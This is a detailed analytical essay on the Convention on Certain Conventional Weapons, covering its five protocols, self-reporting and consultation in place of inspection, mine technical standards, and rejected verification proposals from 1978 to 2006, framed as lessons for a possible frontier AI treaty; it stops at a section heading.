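# Conventional weapons protocols without verification, the 2006 compliance mechanism, and what they imply for frontier AI

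## The Convention, its five protocols and the meaning of verification

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty under which states limit or give up arms that wound soldiers needlessly or strike civilians indiscriminately. It covers mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few others. None of its rules comes with inspection. States write the rules into their own laws and military manuals, report on themselves, and question one another when they have doubts. The Convention has been in force since December 1983, so there are more than forty years of practice from which to judge whether states can rely on a ban that nobody checks. The answer also bears on proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not.

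Fifty-one states negotiated the treaty, according to *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The main text has eleven articles and bans no weapon. It sets out how states join and leave the treaty and how members can add to it. The prohibitions are in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says this design allows the treaty to keep up with new weapons and new kinds of conflict.

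The International Committee of the Red Cross' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) contains the full text of the five protocols. Protocol I prohibits weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Protocol II, known since its revision in 1996 as Amended Protocol II, restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices. Protocol III restricts attacks with incendiary weapons on or near civilians, with the strictest limits on attacks from the air. Protocol IV (1995) prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Protocol V (2003) makes states responsible for clearing, or helping to clear, unexploded and abandoned munitions left by a war.

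A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can add others later. The United Nations' depositary record for the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* shows that the United States joined in March 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiaries only in January 2009. In a war, states that have accepted a protocol must follow its rules toward each other. They must follow them toward a state that has not accepted the protocol only if that state accepts and applies the same rules and gives notice that it does. The original treaty covered wars between states, and a 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for states that accept the amendment.

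The Convention has 128 states parties, according to the depositary record and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* from March 2025. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, gave the same number in November 2026. The most recent states to join were Singapore in 2023 and Trinidad and Tobago in 2024. China, Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel are parties to the Convention and have accepted Amended Protocol II, but they refuse to join the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Myanmar are among the states that have not joined the Convention. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed it in the early 1980s but never ratified it.

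The parties decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal by objecting. The treaty's article on amendments and new protocols does not explicitly require this. It lets a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, call a conference, which "may agree" on changes. States have built the practice of consensus on that wording and repeat it in the mandates of their working groups. The mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons, in a draft meeting report from the United Nations (2025), requires the group to work and to adopt its report by consensus.

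The veto applies to procedure as well as substance. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the meeting restricted observers, so the delegates had to meet informally. At the Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

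Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for the blockage, while *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes it to Russia. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the same result a significant step forward. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries now have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. Any proposal to add inspection to the Convention would be subject to the same veto.

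### What would count as checking

Verification means gathering and judging evidence, independently of a state, on whether it keeps its obligations. Inspection is verification by outsiders who visit sites or examine equipment and records. States can also verify from a distance, for instance with satellites.

Diplomats have used the word "verification" more loosely, including in the Convention's early documents. On signing in 1981, France regretted that the negotiators had not agreed on "the verification of facts which might be alleged" as violations. Italy regretted that a West German proposal for a committee of experts with the same task had not been adopted. Both governments meant fact-finding, an inquiry that starts from an accusation and is narrower than continuous checking.

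A hypothetical case helps distinguish the procedures. Two neighbouring states have accepted Amended Protocol II. After a border clash, deminers sweep a strip of farmland with metal detectors and find nothing. A week later, a farmer steps on a mine there. His government suspects the other state of laying mines that metal detectors cannot find.

The rule requires an anti-personnel mine to return a signal to commonly available detection equipment equal to that of at least eight grams of iron in a single piece. Mines made after 1 January 1997 must have the metal, or a device with the same effect, built in. Soldiers may attach it to older mines before laying them. States that could not immediately comply with the rule for older mines could defer compliance for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force in 1998, so that option expired in 2007.

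Self-reporting is the least demanding option. The accused state reports that all its mines meet the standard. The neighbour learns what the other government is willing to state officially and can hold the statement against it later, but learns nothing new about the mines.

Transparency goes further, because the state releases material from which others can draw their own conclusions, such as design drawings, production figures and maps of minefields. Amended Protocol II requires some transparency. A state that lays mines must record their location, number and type, and must share the records once active hostilities end, though it may withhold them while either army remains on the other's territory. Such a record could save the next farmer. It could also expose the violation, if the army that laid the mines fills it in truthfully and deminers elsewhere already know that the type listed is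 nearly all plastic.

In consultation, the neighbour asks the accused state for an explanation, directly or through the UN Secretary-General. This can clear up an honest mistake, for example if the mine was an old one whose metal plate had come off, a rebel group had laid it, or the deminers had set their detectors badly. If the accused state lies or declines to discuss the matter, consultation produces no finding.

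Fact-finding could establish much more. A team could go to the field, lift a second mine and compare its signal with that of eight grams of iron. If the mine was made after the protocol entered into force, its casing should carry the country of origin, the month and year of production and a serial or lot number. The team could then show that this mine falls short of the standard in this ground, and could probably identify who made it. It would be harder to establish who laid it, because armies capture and buy each other's mines. The team would also learn almost nothing about the depots the mine came from.

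The Convention creates no such team. Amended Protocol II requires its parties to protect UN fact-finding missions from mines, but only if the missions are already working in a state with that state's consent.

With verification proper, inspectors could check the accused state's mines without waiting for the farmer. Suppose they could draw mines at random from the state's depots and pass a detector over each one. If a share *p* of a large stock lacks the metal, a sample of *n* mines will include at least one bad mine with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one mine in a hundred is bad, inspectors will find at least one 63% of the time with a sample of 100 and 95% of the time with a sample of 300. If one in a thousand is bad, a sample of 300 will include one only 26% of the time. So even intrusive inspection gives only a degree of confidence, which depends on how small a violation the inspectors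 want to detect, and it covers only the depots they know about.

Enforcement is what other states do once they believe a violation took place, such as imposing sanctions, cutting military aid or bringing a prosecution. It adds no evidence of the violation. States can punish on suspicion or leave a proven violation unpunished, so a treaty can have verification without enforcement, or enforcement without verification. In a fact sheet last reviewed in 2017, the Arms Control Association says the Convention has neither. It also says the parties failed to agree on any compliance mechanism, but they adopted one in 2006. The parties have self-reporting, consultation and a little transparency.

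### Rules on use and rules on possession

If the inspectors found ten thousand undetectable mines in a depot, they would not have found a violation. Amended Protocol II prohibits states from using such mines or transferring them to others, but not from keeping them. Its technical annex sets requirements for how mines are built, but Article 1 limits the protocol to "the use on land" of these weapons.

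Most of the 1980 Convention's rules restrict only the use of weapons. The foreword to the International Committee of the Red Cross's edition contrasts this with the law on poison gas and germ weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed their use, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 later prohibited developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring them. The table lists the kinds of rule in each protocol and the number of parties in UNODA's list of March 2025.

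| Protocol | Parties | Use | Transfer | Development, production, possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, undetectable fragments | 121 | Ban | No rule | No rule |
| Amended II, mines and booby-traps | 107 | Ban on undetectable anti-personnel mines; limits on other mines and devices | Ban for mines that no party may use; limits for other mines | No ban; technical standards for mines that a state lays |
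| III, incendiary weapons | 117 | Limits on targets and methods | No rule | No rule |
| IV, blinding lasers | 111 | Ban | Ban | No rule |
| V, explosive remnants of war | 99 | No ban; duties to record use and to clear afterwards | No rule | Voluntary good practice |

How much a treaty needs inspectors depends on whether it restricts the use of a weapon or its production and possession. A state that breaks a rule on use does so during a war, in front of people who have every reason to complain. An incendiary bomb on a town leaves burns, photographs and bomb casings in places that the attacker may not control. If a surgeon treating a wound feels splinters that the X-ray does not show, they are evidence of a breach of Protocol I. A state can break a rule on production or possession for years on its own territory, with no victim and no hostile witness, so someone has to go there and inspect.

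Transfers fall in between, because at least two parties know of a sale and goods that cross a border can leave a paper trail, but the delivery itself injures nobody. Amended Protocol II forbids its parties to transfer undetectable anti-personnel mines to anyone, or any mines to recipients other than states and their authorised agencies. Protocol IV forbids the transfer of blinding lasers to any state or non-state entity, but a state may still develop and stockpile them for itself.

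Not every violation of a use rule is fully visible. The explosion of the farmer's mine showed that a mine had been laid, but not who had laid it. Protocol IV covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and excludes blindness caused incidentally by the lawful use of other lasers, such as those aimed at optical equipment. Doctors could document the blinded soldiers, but whether the weapon was unlawful would depend on what its designers intended. The proof of that would be in the files of the state that built it, so secrecy would hinder verification of this rule on use just as it does for a rule on production.

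The treaty does prevent a state from quickly escaping its prohibitions by withdrawing before it uses a forbidden weapon. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, and if the state is at war at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

### How much checking is enough

Arms control usually requires verification to be "effective" rather than certain. The standard definition comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, who testified to the US Senate in 1988 on the treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He considered verification effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1972 model safeguards agreement similarly aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material,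 and for deterrence through the risk of early detection.

Detection is timely if *D* + *R* < *A*, where *D* is the time from the start of a violation until others discover it, *R* is the time they then need to respond, and *A* is the time from the start of the violation until it gives the violator a decisive advantage. Inspections aim to shorten *D*, and a state can shorten *R* by maintaining its own defences. *A* depends mostly on the weapon. If a violation is too small ever to give a decisive advantage, *A* is infinite, so the standard ignores it.

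In the farmer's case, *A* is very long. Undetectable mines slow an army and make clearance slow and deadly, but a state is unlikely to win a war because it left eight grams of iron out of its mines. The neighbour's generals can learn of the violation months late without much military harm, but the farmer needed to know sooner. Timely detection, as Nitze defined it, protects states from each other. The Convention exists largely to protect soldiers and civilians from particular injuries, and discovering a violation through the first casualty is too late for that purpose. The lack of inspection may therefore harm the people in the minefield much more than it harms the governments that signed the treaty.

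The result is different for a weapon that a state could build in secret and that would decide a conflict soon after it was ready. *D* is long, because producing the weapon injures nobody who might complain, and *A* is short. A ban on such a weapon could fail before anyone knew that a party had broken it.

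## What the protocols require in place of inspection

A state's duties in place of accepting inspectors depend on which protocols it has joined. A state bound only by Protocols I and III has to teach the rules to its soldiers and population, and the treaty texts require no other evidence of good faith. A party to Amended Protocol II must also pass legislation, punish violations, submit reports and consult other parties.

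The table compares the duties in the treaty texts, as the International Committee of the Red Cross printed them, and includes the reporting deadlines that later conferences set. It leaves out the general compliance mechanism of 2006, which supplements these duties.

| Text | Orders and training | Laws and punishment | Reports | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 6 (binds every party) | Teach the rules in military instruction; spread knowledge of them in the country | None | None | None |
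| Protocol I, undetectable fragments | Nothing further | None | None | None |
| Amended Protocol II, Articles 13 and 14 | Military instructions, operating procedures, training suited to each person's duties | Laws and other steps against violations; criminal penalties for wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians | Every year by 31 March, on any of six subjects | Annual conference; talks directly or through the UN Secretary-General |
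| Protocol III, incendiary weapons | Nothing further | None | None | None |
| Protocol IV, blinding lasers, Article 2 | Training and other precautions in the use of lawful lasers | None | None | None |
| Protocol V, explosive remnants, Articles 10 and 11 | Instructions, procedures and training, for civilian agencies as well as armed forces | None | First report within 180 days, then yearly by 31 March | Conferences when a majority of at least 18 parties agrees; talks directly or through the Secretary-General |

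### National implementation

Article 6 of the Convention requires states to make the treaty and the protocols they have accepted known "as widely as possible" in their countries, in peace and in war, and in particular to include the study of these texts in their programmes of military instruction. The article does not set a syllabus, a number of hours or a rank at which teaching should begin, so a government can claim to have complied whether it gives recruits one lecture or drills its artillery officers in choosing targets.

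Training soldiers achieves little for Protocol I. The protocol is a single sentence about what a weapon's fragments are made of, and the manufacturer decides that long before the weapon reaches a soldier. Those who design and buy munitions most need to know the rule, but Article 6 does not single them out.

Protocol III depends much more on trained soldiers because it leaves a good deal to judgment in the field. Aircraft may never use incendiary weapons against a military target inside a concentration of civilians. Ground forces may, but only if the target is "clearly separated" from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions to confine the fire to it. Whoever gives the order must decide how much separation is enough and know whether the munition counts as incendiary, which depends on what its makers "primarily designed" it to do. Tracers, smoke and illuminating rounds do not count,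 even if they start fires. Yet Protocol III has only one article of definitions and one of prohibitions, and none on compliance. It does not oblige a state to write these distinctions into its orders, punish a commander who ignores them or report an attack.

Article 2 of Protocol IV adds a specific duty to train. It concerns lasers that remain lawful, which might include those that measure distance or guide a missile. States must take all feasible precautions to keep these lasers from permanently blinding people, including "training of their armed forces and other practical measures". The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight, so severe that the victim sees worse than 20/200 on a standard eye chart with both eyes open. Such a person cannot make out at 20 feet what a healthy eye reads at 200. A doctor can measure this loss, but the protocol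 gives no corresponding figure for the laser, such as a limit on its power, that an engineer could test the weapon against.

Article 11 of Protocol V requires states to have their armed forces "and relevant agencies or departments" issue instructions and train their staff. Including agencies and departments makes sense for a protocol about clearing up after a war, since civilian bodies may do much of the work. The article does not mention criminal law.

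Amended Protocol II requires the most. Article 14 obliges each party to take "all appropriate steps", including legislation, to prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control. That wording covers rebels as well as soldiers. In a civil war the protocol's restrictions bind every side, but only states must report and consult, so the protocol relies mainly on a state's own courts to hold armed groups to the rules.

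States must ensure criminal penalties only for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians by breaking the protocol in connection with an armed conflict. An officer who lays undetectable mines that maim only enemy soldiers, or who never draws the map of his minefield, has also broken the protocol, but whether he has committed a crime depends on what his own legislature considered appropriate. If his government declines to prosecute, the protocol does not give another state or an international court the right to try him.

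Article 14 also requires armed forces to issue instructions and operating procedures, and to train people in proportion to their duties, so a combat engineer should learn more about mines than a clerk. Outsiders can compare a statute, and a military manual if the army publishes it, with the protocol, but they can't tell from these documents whether a platoon fences its minefield when it is short of wire and under fire.

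### The technical standards and 10,000 mines

Amended Protocol II regulates mines as well as the people who lay them. Article 3 requires the weapons to comply strictly with the standards in the protocol's Technical Annex.

Anyone who reaches a mined area can check some of these standards. If an army lays anti-personnel mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves, it must mark the area, protect it with a fence or other barrier, and have soldiers monitor it. It must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless it hands the area to another state's forces that accept the same responsibilities. Warning signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border. A triangular sign must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres, and a square one at least 15 centimetres a side. However, troops may leave mines that throw their fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees unfenced for up to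 72 hours if they stay close by and keep civilians out.

The standards for detection and lifespan are harder to check because they concern what is inside the casing. Suppose an army fires 10,000 anti-personnel mines into a valley by artillery. The protocol calls these mines "remotely-delivered", as it does mines delivered by rocket or dropped from an aircraft.

All 10,000 mines must meet the 8-gram detectability standard, and the annex does not allow any percentage to fail. If the manufacturer uses iron to meet the standard, the batch needs 80 kilograms, so the cost of the metal is hardly an obstacle.

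At least 90% of the mines must also self-destruct within 30 days, which should leave at most 1,000 of the original 10,000. Each mine must have a back-up self-deactivation mechanism that makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. Together, the two mechanisms must ensure that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, or at most 10 of the original 10,000.

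These limits determine how reliable the back-up must be. If a share *s* of the mines fails to self-destruct, and the back-up fails on a share *d* of those, the standard requires *s* × *d* ≤ 0.001. A mine design that only just meets the first limit has *s* = 0.1, so *d* can be at most 0.01. Out of 10,000 such mines, 1,000 fail to self-destruct, and the back-up must disable at least 990 of them. If the self-destruct mechanism fails on only 2%, 200 mines remain and the back-up may fail on 5% of them, which again leaves 10 working mines.

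Those 990 disabled mines are still in the ground and still contain their explosive. A metal detector responds to them just as it does to the 10 that work, and a deminer who cannot tell the difference has to treat all 1,000 as live. An army can therefore meet the standard and still leave a minefield that is slow and dangerous to clear.

The wording leaves some room for dispute. The percentages apply to "activated" mines. If 500 of the 10,000 failed to arm on landing, the limits apply to the other 9,500, and allow 950 of those to remain unexploded after 30 days and 9 to still work after 120. The annex also requires mines to be "designed and constructed" to achieve these rates. A bad result in one valley would be evidence of a faulty design, but the state could reply that the design was sound and the conditions unusual.

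Laboratory tests could settle much of this. To test detectability, technicians would bury a mine and an 8-gram piece of iron at the same depth and pass the same detector over both. They would have to choose the depth, the soil and the detector themselves, because the annex refers only to "commonly-available" equipment.

Testing the lifespan takes more mines and more time. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance that *n* mines in a row would all self-destruct would be 0.9^*n*, which falls below 5% at 29 mines. So if a laboratory arms 29 mines and all of them explode within 30 days, it can be fairly confident that the design meets the first limit. By the same reasoning, testing the limit of one in 1,000 would take 2,995 mines, with none still working after 120 days. The laboratory could use far fewer by disconnecting the self-destruct mechanism and testing the back-up alone. A run of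 299 mines without a failure would suggest that the back-up fails less than 1% of the time. That is enough for a mine that meets the first limit, because 1% of 10% is one in 1,000.

An army with its own proving ground could do all this, but the protocol gives no outsider the right to. None of its articles lets another party, the UN or the Red Cross take mines from a depot, visit a factory or read the manufacturer's test results. The fact-finding missions protected by Article 12 must respect the host's laws, and they need express permission to release information the host gives them in confidence. The protocol provides for a UN assessment only when a state asks the UN for help clearing mines. The Secretary-General may then assess the situation and report to the parties, chiefly on what assistance the state needs. According to a U.S. Senate report on the amended protocol, the United States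 had wanted "an effective mechanism to verify compliance" with the mine rules, but the 1996 text does not contain one.

A dispute over American mines in Kuwait suggests how far a producer's figure can differ from what people find on the ground. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, recounts findings from *U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002), by Congress's auditors at the GAO. US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 war. The reported dud rate of 0.01% implied about 12 duds, but a contractor working for Kuwait found 1,977 in just one of seven battlefield sectors, more than 160 times the number expected for the whole war. The Department of Defense objected to the auditors' draft, saying it contained factual inaccuracies and speculation, and according to POGO the department does not support these figures.

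The war predated the amended protocol, so there was no breach. Even under today's rules, the count would not have proved one. The 1,977 duds were 1.7% of the mines used, well within the 10% that may remain after 30 days. The stricter limit would have allowed 118 working mines out of 118,000, but a count of duds does not show how many still worked. Some of the mines were also anti-vehicle mines, for which the protocol sets no failure rate. If the contractor's count is roughly right, the official rate was far too low. The discrepancy was discovered because Kuwait controlled the ground afterwards and paid to have it cleared.

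The nine-year deferral also covered the lifespan standards for mines made before the protocol entered into force. It ended on 3 December 2007 for every state, regardless of when it joined. Until then, a state that chose to defer had to minimise its use of the old mines as far as feasible. Remotely delivered ones had to have at least one of the two safety mechanisms in working order, and other mines outside marked areas had to deactivate themselves. The ban on transferring undetectable mines applied to the old stock from the start.

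When the period ended, armies could no longer lawfully lay old mines that did not meet the detectability standard, but they could still keep them. Governments did not have to certify that they had modified or destroyed their stocks, although they could mention the subject in their annual reports.

### Reporting

Article 13 of Amended Protocol II states that the parties "shall provide annual reports" to the UN Secretary-General, who must circulate them to all parties before the annual conference. The duty to report is firm, but the content is largely up to the state, because the reports may deal with "any of the following matters":

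- how the state has informed its armed forces and civilians about the protocol
- mine clearance and rehabilitation
- steps to meet the technical requirements
- legislation
- international cooperation and exchange of technical information
- anything else relevant

The list does not include the number of mines in stock, where the army laid them that year, or accusations from other states. A government that writes at length about its lessons for schoolchildren and says nothing about its mines has arguably met the requirement. The army with the 10,000 mines could write under "technical requirements" that its mines meet the standard, and the article does not require it to attach test results.

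The arrangements make reporting easy. According to UNODA's *State submissions of Amended Protocol II national annual reports*, each report covers a calendar year and is due by 31 March of the next. Before a decision in 2010, the recommended deadline was eight weeks before the conference. States can use standard forms, lettered A to G, and a guide that has no legal status and that each government may adapt. A state with nothing new to report under a heading can send a one-page summary sheet instead of the form. A table in the United Nations' *Final document* (2025) shows that Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, the Holy See, Iceland and Latvia sent only the summary sheet in 2025.

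Protocol V has a weaker textual basis for its reports. Article 10 only lists "national reporting or updating on an annual basis" among the matters for the parties' conferences to consider. The first conference set up a reporting system, which UNODA's *Protocol V National Annual Reports and Database* describes. A new party's first report is due 180 days after the protocol takes effect for it, and an update is due by 31 March each year. The subjects follow the protocol's articles, from clearance and record-keeping to help for victims, and include compliance with Article 11. States have to cover them only "if applicable". The coordinators' *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts* (United Nations, 2025) calls annual reporting an obligation and cites Article 10. The parties have treated it as one, though the article does not state that they "shall" report.

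The guide to Protocol V reports (United Nations 2009, French version) includes one pointed question, on whether the reporting state's own operations since the protocol entered into force left explosive remnants on territory it does not control. If so, the state should describe, where possible, what help it gave with clearing them. An honest answer could show a neighbouring country which state left the shells in its fields and whether that state had helped to remove them. But the guide is only a checklist that governments use at their discretion.

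Other governments are the main readers of the reports. Under Amended Protocol II, a group of experts meets before the annual conference, usually for two days, to review matters arising from the reports and to discuss improvised explosive devices. UNODA keeps a database of the reports since 2006. The Implementation Support Unit, the small UN staff in Geneva that serves the Convention, receives the reports and helps states that ask, for instance with revising a law or a manual. In 2022, officeholders of the Convention also asked it for short analyses of the reports. Its analysis of reports under the 2006 mechanism used only those that governments had chosen to make public (CCW Implementation Support Unit, 2024). The unit has no power to send anyone to inspect the mines.

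Some governments withhold all or part of their reports from the other parties. In 2025, according to the United Nations document, Maldives, Mauritius and South Korea marked theirs as unavailable to other parties. Cabo Verde released only its form on spreading knowledge of the protocol, and Iraq withheld its form on mine clearance. This is hard to reconcile with Article 13, under which the reports go to every party. The South Korean case matters most, because the country maintains minefields along its border with North Korea.

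The protocols prescribe no consequence for a state that does not submit a report. It keeps its seat and its veto. In 2025, 68 of the 107 parties to Amended Protocol II had reported. The conference's table had a dash beside most of the others, and the conference adopted no decision about them. A South African diplomat opened the meeting as outgoing president and a Slovenian became one of the vice-presidents, though neither country had filed a report. Spain's report arrived on 6 November, more than seven months late and five days before the conference, and was listed with the rest. Under Protocol V, 24 of the 99 parties have never reported, and delegations at the 2025 experts' meeting called for seminars and training. In a presentation on the same protocol, the CCW Implementation Support Unit noted that reports come in all year and "strongly encouraged" the states that had not reported to do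 so.

A harsher response would be hard to justify, because a state may fail to report for many reasons. The states without a report in 2025 included Nauru and Grenada, which probably had few officials to spare and little to declare, as well as Mali and Burkina Faso, which were fighting insurgencies. Other governments cannot tell neglect from concealment by the missing reports alone. They also learn little about a state's conduct in war from a punctual report. Russia and Ukraine both reported on time in March 2025, three years into a full-scale war with each other.

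### Consultation

Amended Protocol II and Protocol V have almost the same clause on consultation. The parties undertake to consult and cooperate, directly, through the UN Secretary-General or through "other appropriate international procedures", to resolve any problems with the interpretation and application of the protocol. This suits honest disagreements, for example over which mine detectors count as commonly available. A state can also use the clause to raise a suspected violation, but it sets no deadline for a reply, does not oblige the other side to produce documents and provides no next step if the talks fail. The Secretary-General can carry messages, but the clause does not require him to investigate or to decide who is right. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is stricter, giving a party 28 days to answer a formal request for clarification received through the Secretary-General.

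Suppose the valley belongs to a neighbouring state, whose deminers find 40 mines there that still work after 120 days. The limit for 10,000 mines is 10, so the neighbour asks for an explanation. The other government replies that it fired 40,000, in which case the standard permits 40 working mines. The neighbour cannot check this, because the limit is a rate and only the army that fired the mines knows the total.

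That army's minefield records must show the total, but it may withhold them as long as either side's forces remain on the other's territory. Until it releases them, the neighbour has no agreed figure to judge its 40 mines against. Even then, the neighbour has to rely on a number the accused army recorded itself. A careful survey of the valley might show that 40,000 was implausible, and the neighbour could publish the result, but the protocol has no body to rule on it.

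The neighbour could also take the matter to the annual conference. Article 13 gives the conference four tasks: to review how the protocol is working, to consider matters arising from the national reports, to prepare review conferences and to discuss technology that protects civilians from mines. A delegate can accuse a state from the floor and the state can deny it, but the conference's tasks do not include deciding whether the state has broken the rules.

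The parties have little time for such exchanges. In November 2025 the conference held a single plenary meeting, and the parties could not agree to adopt its agenda or confirm its rules of procedure, according to the United Nations document. They did adopt a final document and set the experts' work for the following year. The next experts' meeting is scheduled for 10 and 11 November 2026 (UNODA, 2026). Protocol V does not guarantee even an annual conference, since its parties meet only if a majority of them, and at least eighteen, agree.

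Protocols I, III and IV and the main text of the Convention have no clause on consultation. Before the 2006 decision, a government that suspected another of using blinding lasers had no treaty procedure for asking about it. It could write to the other government or raise the matter at a meeting of the parties, as it could have done without the protocol.

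## Why states refused inspection between 1978 and 2006

Some governments wanted the Convention to include a way to investigate such suspicions. They proposed one while drafting the treaty in 1978–1980, while rewriting the mines protocol in 1994–1996, and again in negotiations from 2001. They rarely asked for routine inspection of depots and factories. Most of their proposals provided only for fact-finding, and the parties did not agree even to that.

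### The proposals and what became of them

The table shows the main texts, including rival drafts that left inquiries out.

| Proposal | Who could start an inquiry | Who would conduct it | Consent of the accused state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee of experts, 1980 | Any party | A committee with one expert from each party | Not mentioned, but no right of entry either |
| Verification commission, 1994–1995 (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, United States) | Any party that supplied evidence | The commission, with a team of experts from a list of state nominees | Not needed |
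| Commission of states parties, 1994–1995 (Russia) | No inquiry | – | – |
| Self-reporting, 1995 (China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan) | No inquiry | – | – |
| Articles 7 bis and 7 ter, 2001 (South Africa) | No inquiry | – | – |
| Two-stage procedure, 2001 (European Union) | One or more parties | Either a standing commission of 15 or the committee of 1980 | For the commission of 15, each state chooses whether to recognise it |
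| Compliance annex, 2001 (United States) | Any party | A meeting of the parties, with a team of ten experts | Given in advance, by accepting the optional annex |

According to UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism*, some states asked for a compliance or monitoring mechanism during the original negotiations. The United Nations' *Working Paper on Compliance* (2002) describes one such proposal, which a group of countries presented at the UN General Assembly in 1980. Once a party asked for an inquiry, the UN Secretary-General would have had a month to convene a committee of experts. The experts could seek information from states, organisations and individuals, and could submit differing views if they did not agree on a common report. They would have had no right of entry, so they would have seen only the territory that the accused state chose to show them. When Italy signed the treaty, it regretted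 that a West German proposal, probably this one, had not been adopted.

Governments returned to the idea when they began rewriting the mines protocol. The United Nations' *Rapport intérimaire du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux* (1994) contains a full draft of the procedure. A party would send its evidence to the Secretary-General, who would have a week to convene a verification commission. The commission would have 48 hours to decide whether to hold an inquiry. If it sent experts, the accused state would get at least 24 hours' notice. The team could question anyone who might be connected with the violation, and would have the right to enter every area and installation where it might find evidence. It could not include nationals of the states at war or of the state that had asked for the inquiry. The team would have to submit its report within a week of leaving.

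One draft required the commission to vote for an inquiry before it could begin, while another let the inquiry go ahead unless two thirds of the members present and voting stopped it. By January 1995 the seven sponsors had settled on the second rule, which favoured the accuser, according to UN conference documents. The Convention had 57 parties when the negotiations ended in May 1996. If all of them had voted, the accused state would have needed 38 votes to stop an inquiry, and the accuser would have needed only 19 allies to keep it going. The same rule applied to sending experts into the field.

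Even this commission would have investigated only the use of mines. Another clause in the draft, bracketed because delegations had not agreed on it, would have required states to declare and destroy their stocks of certain mines. It did not provide for anyone to check the declarations.

China, Cuba, India, Pakistan and Iran (which attended only as an observer) offered a rival article that relied on national laws, training and an annual report. A footnote to the commission's text recorded that "a group of countries", unnamed but presumably including these five, did not accept verification for this protocol at all. Russia proposed something in between, a commission of all the parties that would meet regularly in Geneva, read the national reports and vote if it could not reach consensus. Some states rejected this commission too, even though it would have had no power to investigate.

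The United States proposed a compliance annex at the Review Conference itself, but the protocol the parties adopted on 3 May 1996 had no commission and no inquiry. It went further than the five states' draft by providing for annual conferences and criminal penalties, but its reporting provisions were weaker. Each report "shall contain" six subjects under the draft, including civilian casualties from mines on the state's territory. The adopted article made the subjects optional and left out casualties.

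South Africa and the European Union submitted new papers for the last preparatory meeting before the Second Review Conference. United Nations records date the meeting to 24–28 September 2001. South Africa's Articles 7 bis and 7 ter would have extended to the whole Convention much of what Amended Protocol II already required. Article 7 bis provided for conferences of the parties and for national reports on training, legislation, compliance and technical cooperation. Article 7 ter covered preventive laws, military instructions, consultation, and criminal penalties for wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians. States bound only by the protocols on fragments, incendiaries or lasers would have taken on new duties. A government that suspected one of these states of a violation would have had the right to consult it but no means of establishing the facts.

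The European Union wanted to start by assuming that states comply. If a violation seemed serious enough and talks did not resolve it, the parties would establish the facts together, using either the 1980 committee or an existing commission under the Geneva Conventions.

The American annex kept the core of the 1995 commission, including the two-thirds vote needed to stop an inquiry, but weakened almost all the other terms. States could decline the annex. The meeting that considered a complaint had four weeks to convene instead of one, and the accused state got 72 hours' notice instead of 24. The experts could stay for at most two weeks, with no more than one week at any site. If they found a violation, the meeting could ask the state to correct it or refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto.

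In July 2002, the chair of the expert group set the three texts side by side in document CCW/GGE/II/WP.7. More than three years later, the parties had still not chosen among them. The United Nations' *Adopt Decision to Hold Third Review Conference in 2006* (2005) reports that they passed the question to François Rivasseau, the French ambassador who was to preside over that conference. The United Nations' *Procedural Report* (2006) shows that the parties had to adopt his report on compliance by consensus, a condition they did not attach to his report on a sponsorship programme.

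Rivasseau's draft of 16 August 2006 was titled as an amendment to the Convention, but by 1 September it had become a "Revised Draft Proposal on Compliance". An amendment binds only the states that accept it, and by November 2005 only 44 of the 100 parties had accepted the 2001 amendment on civil wars. A conference decision could cover every party at once, though with less legal weight. The decision the parties took in November 2006 provides for reports, consultation and a pool of experts, but not for inquiries into alleged violations.

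### Whether there was anything to inspect

Delegates who opposed an inquiry seldom gave their reasons on the record. Some of the arguments against inspection come from speeches, but others have to be inferred from the safeguards in the drafts.

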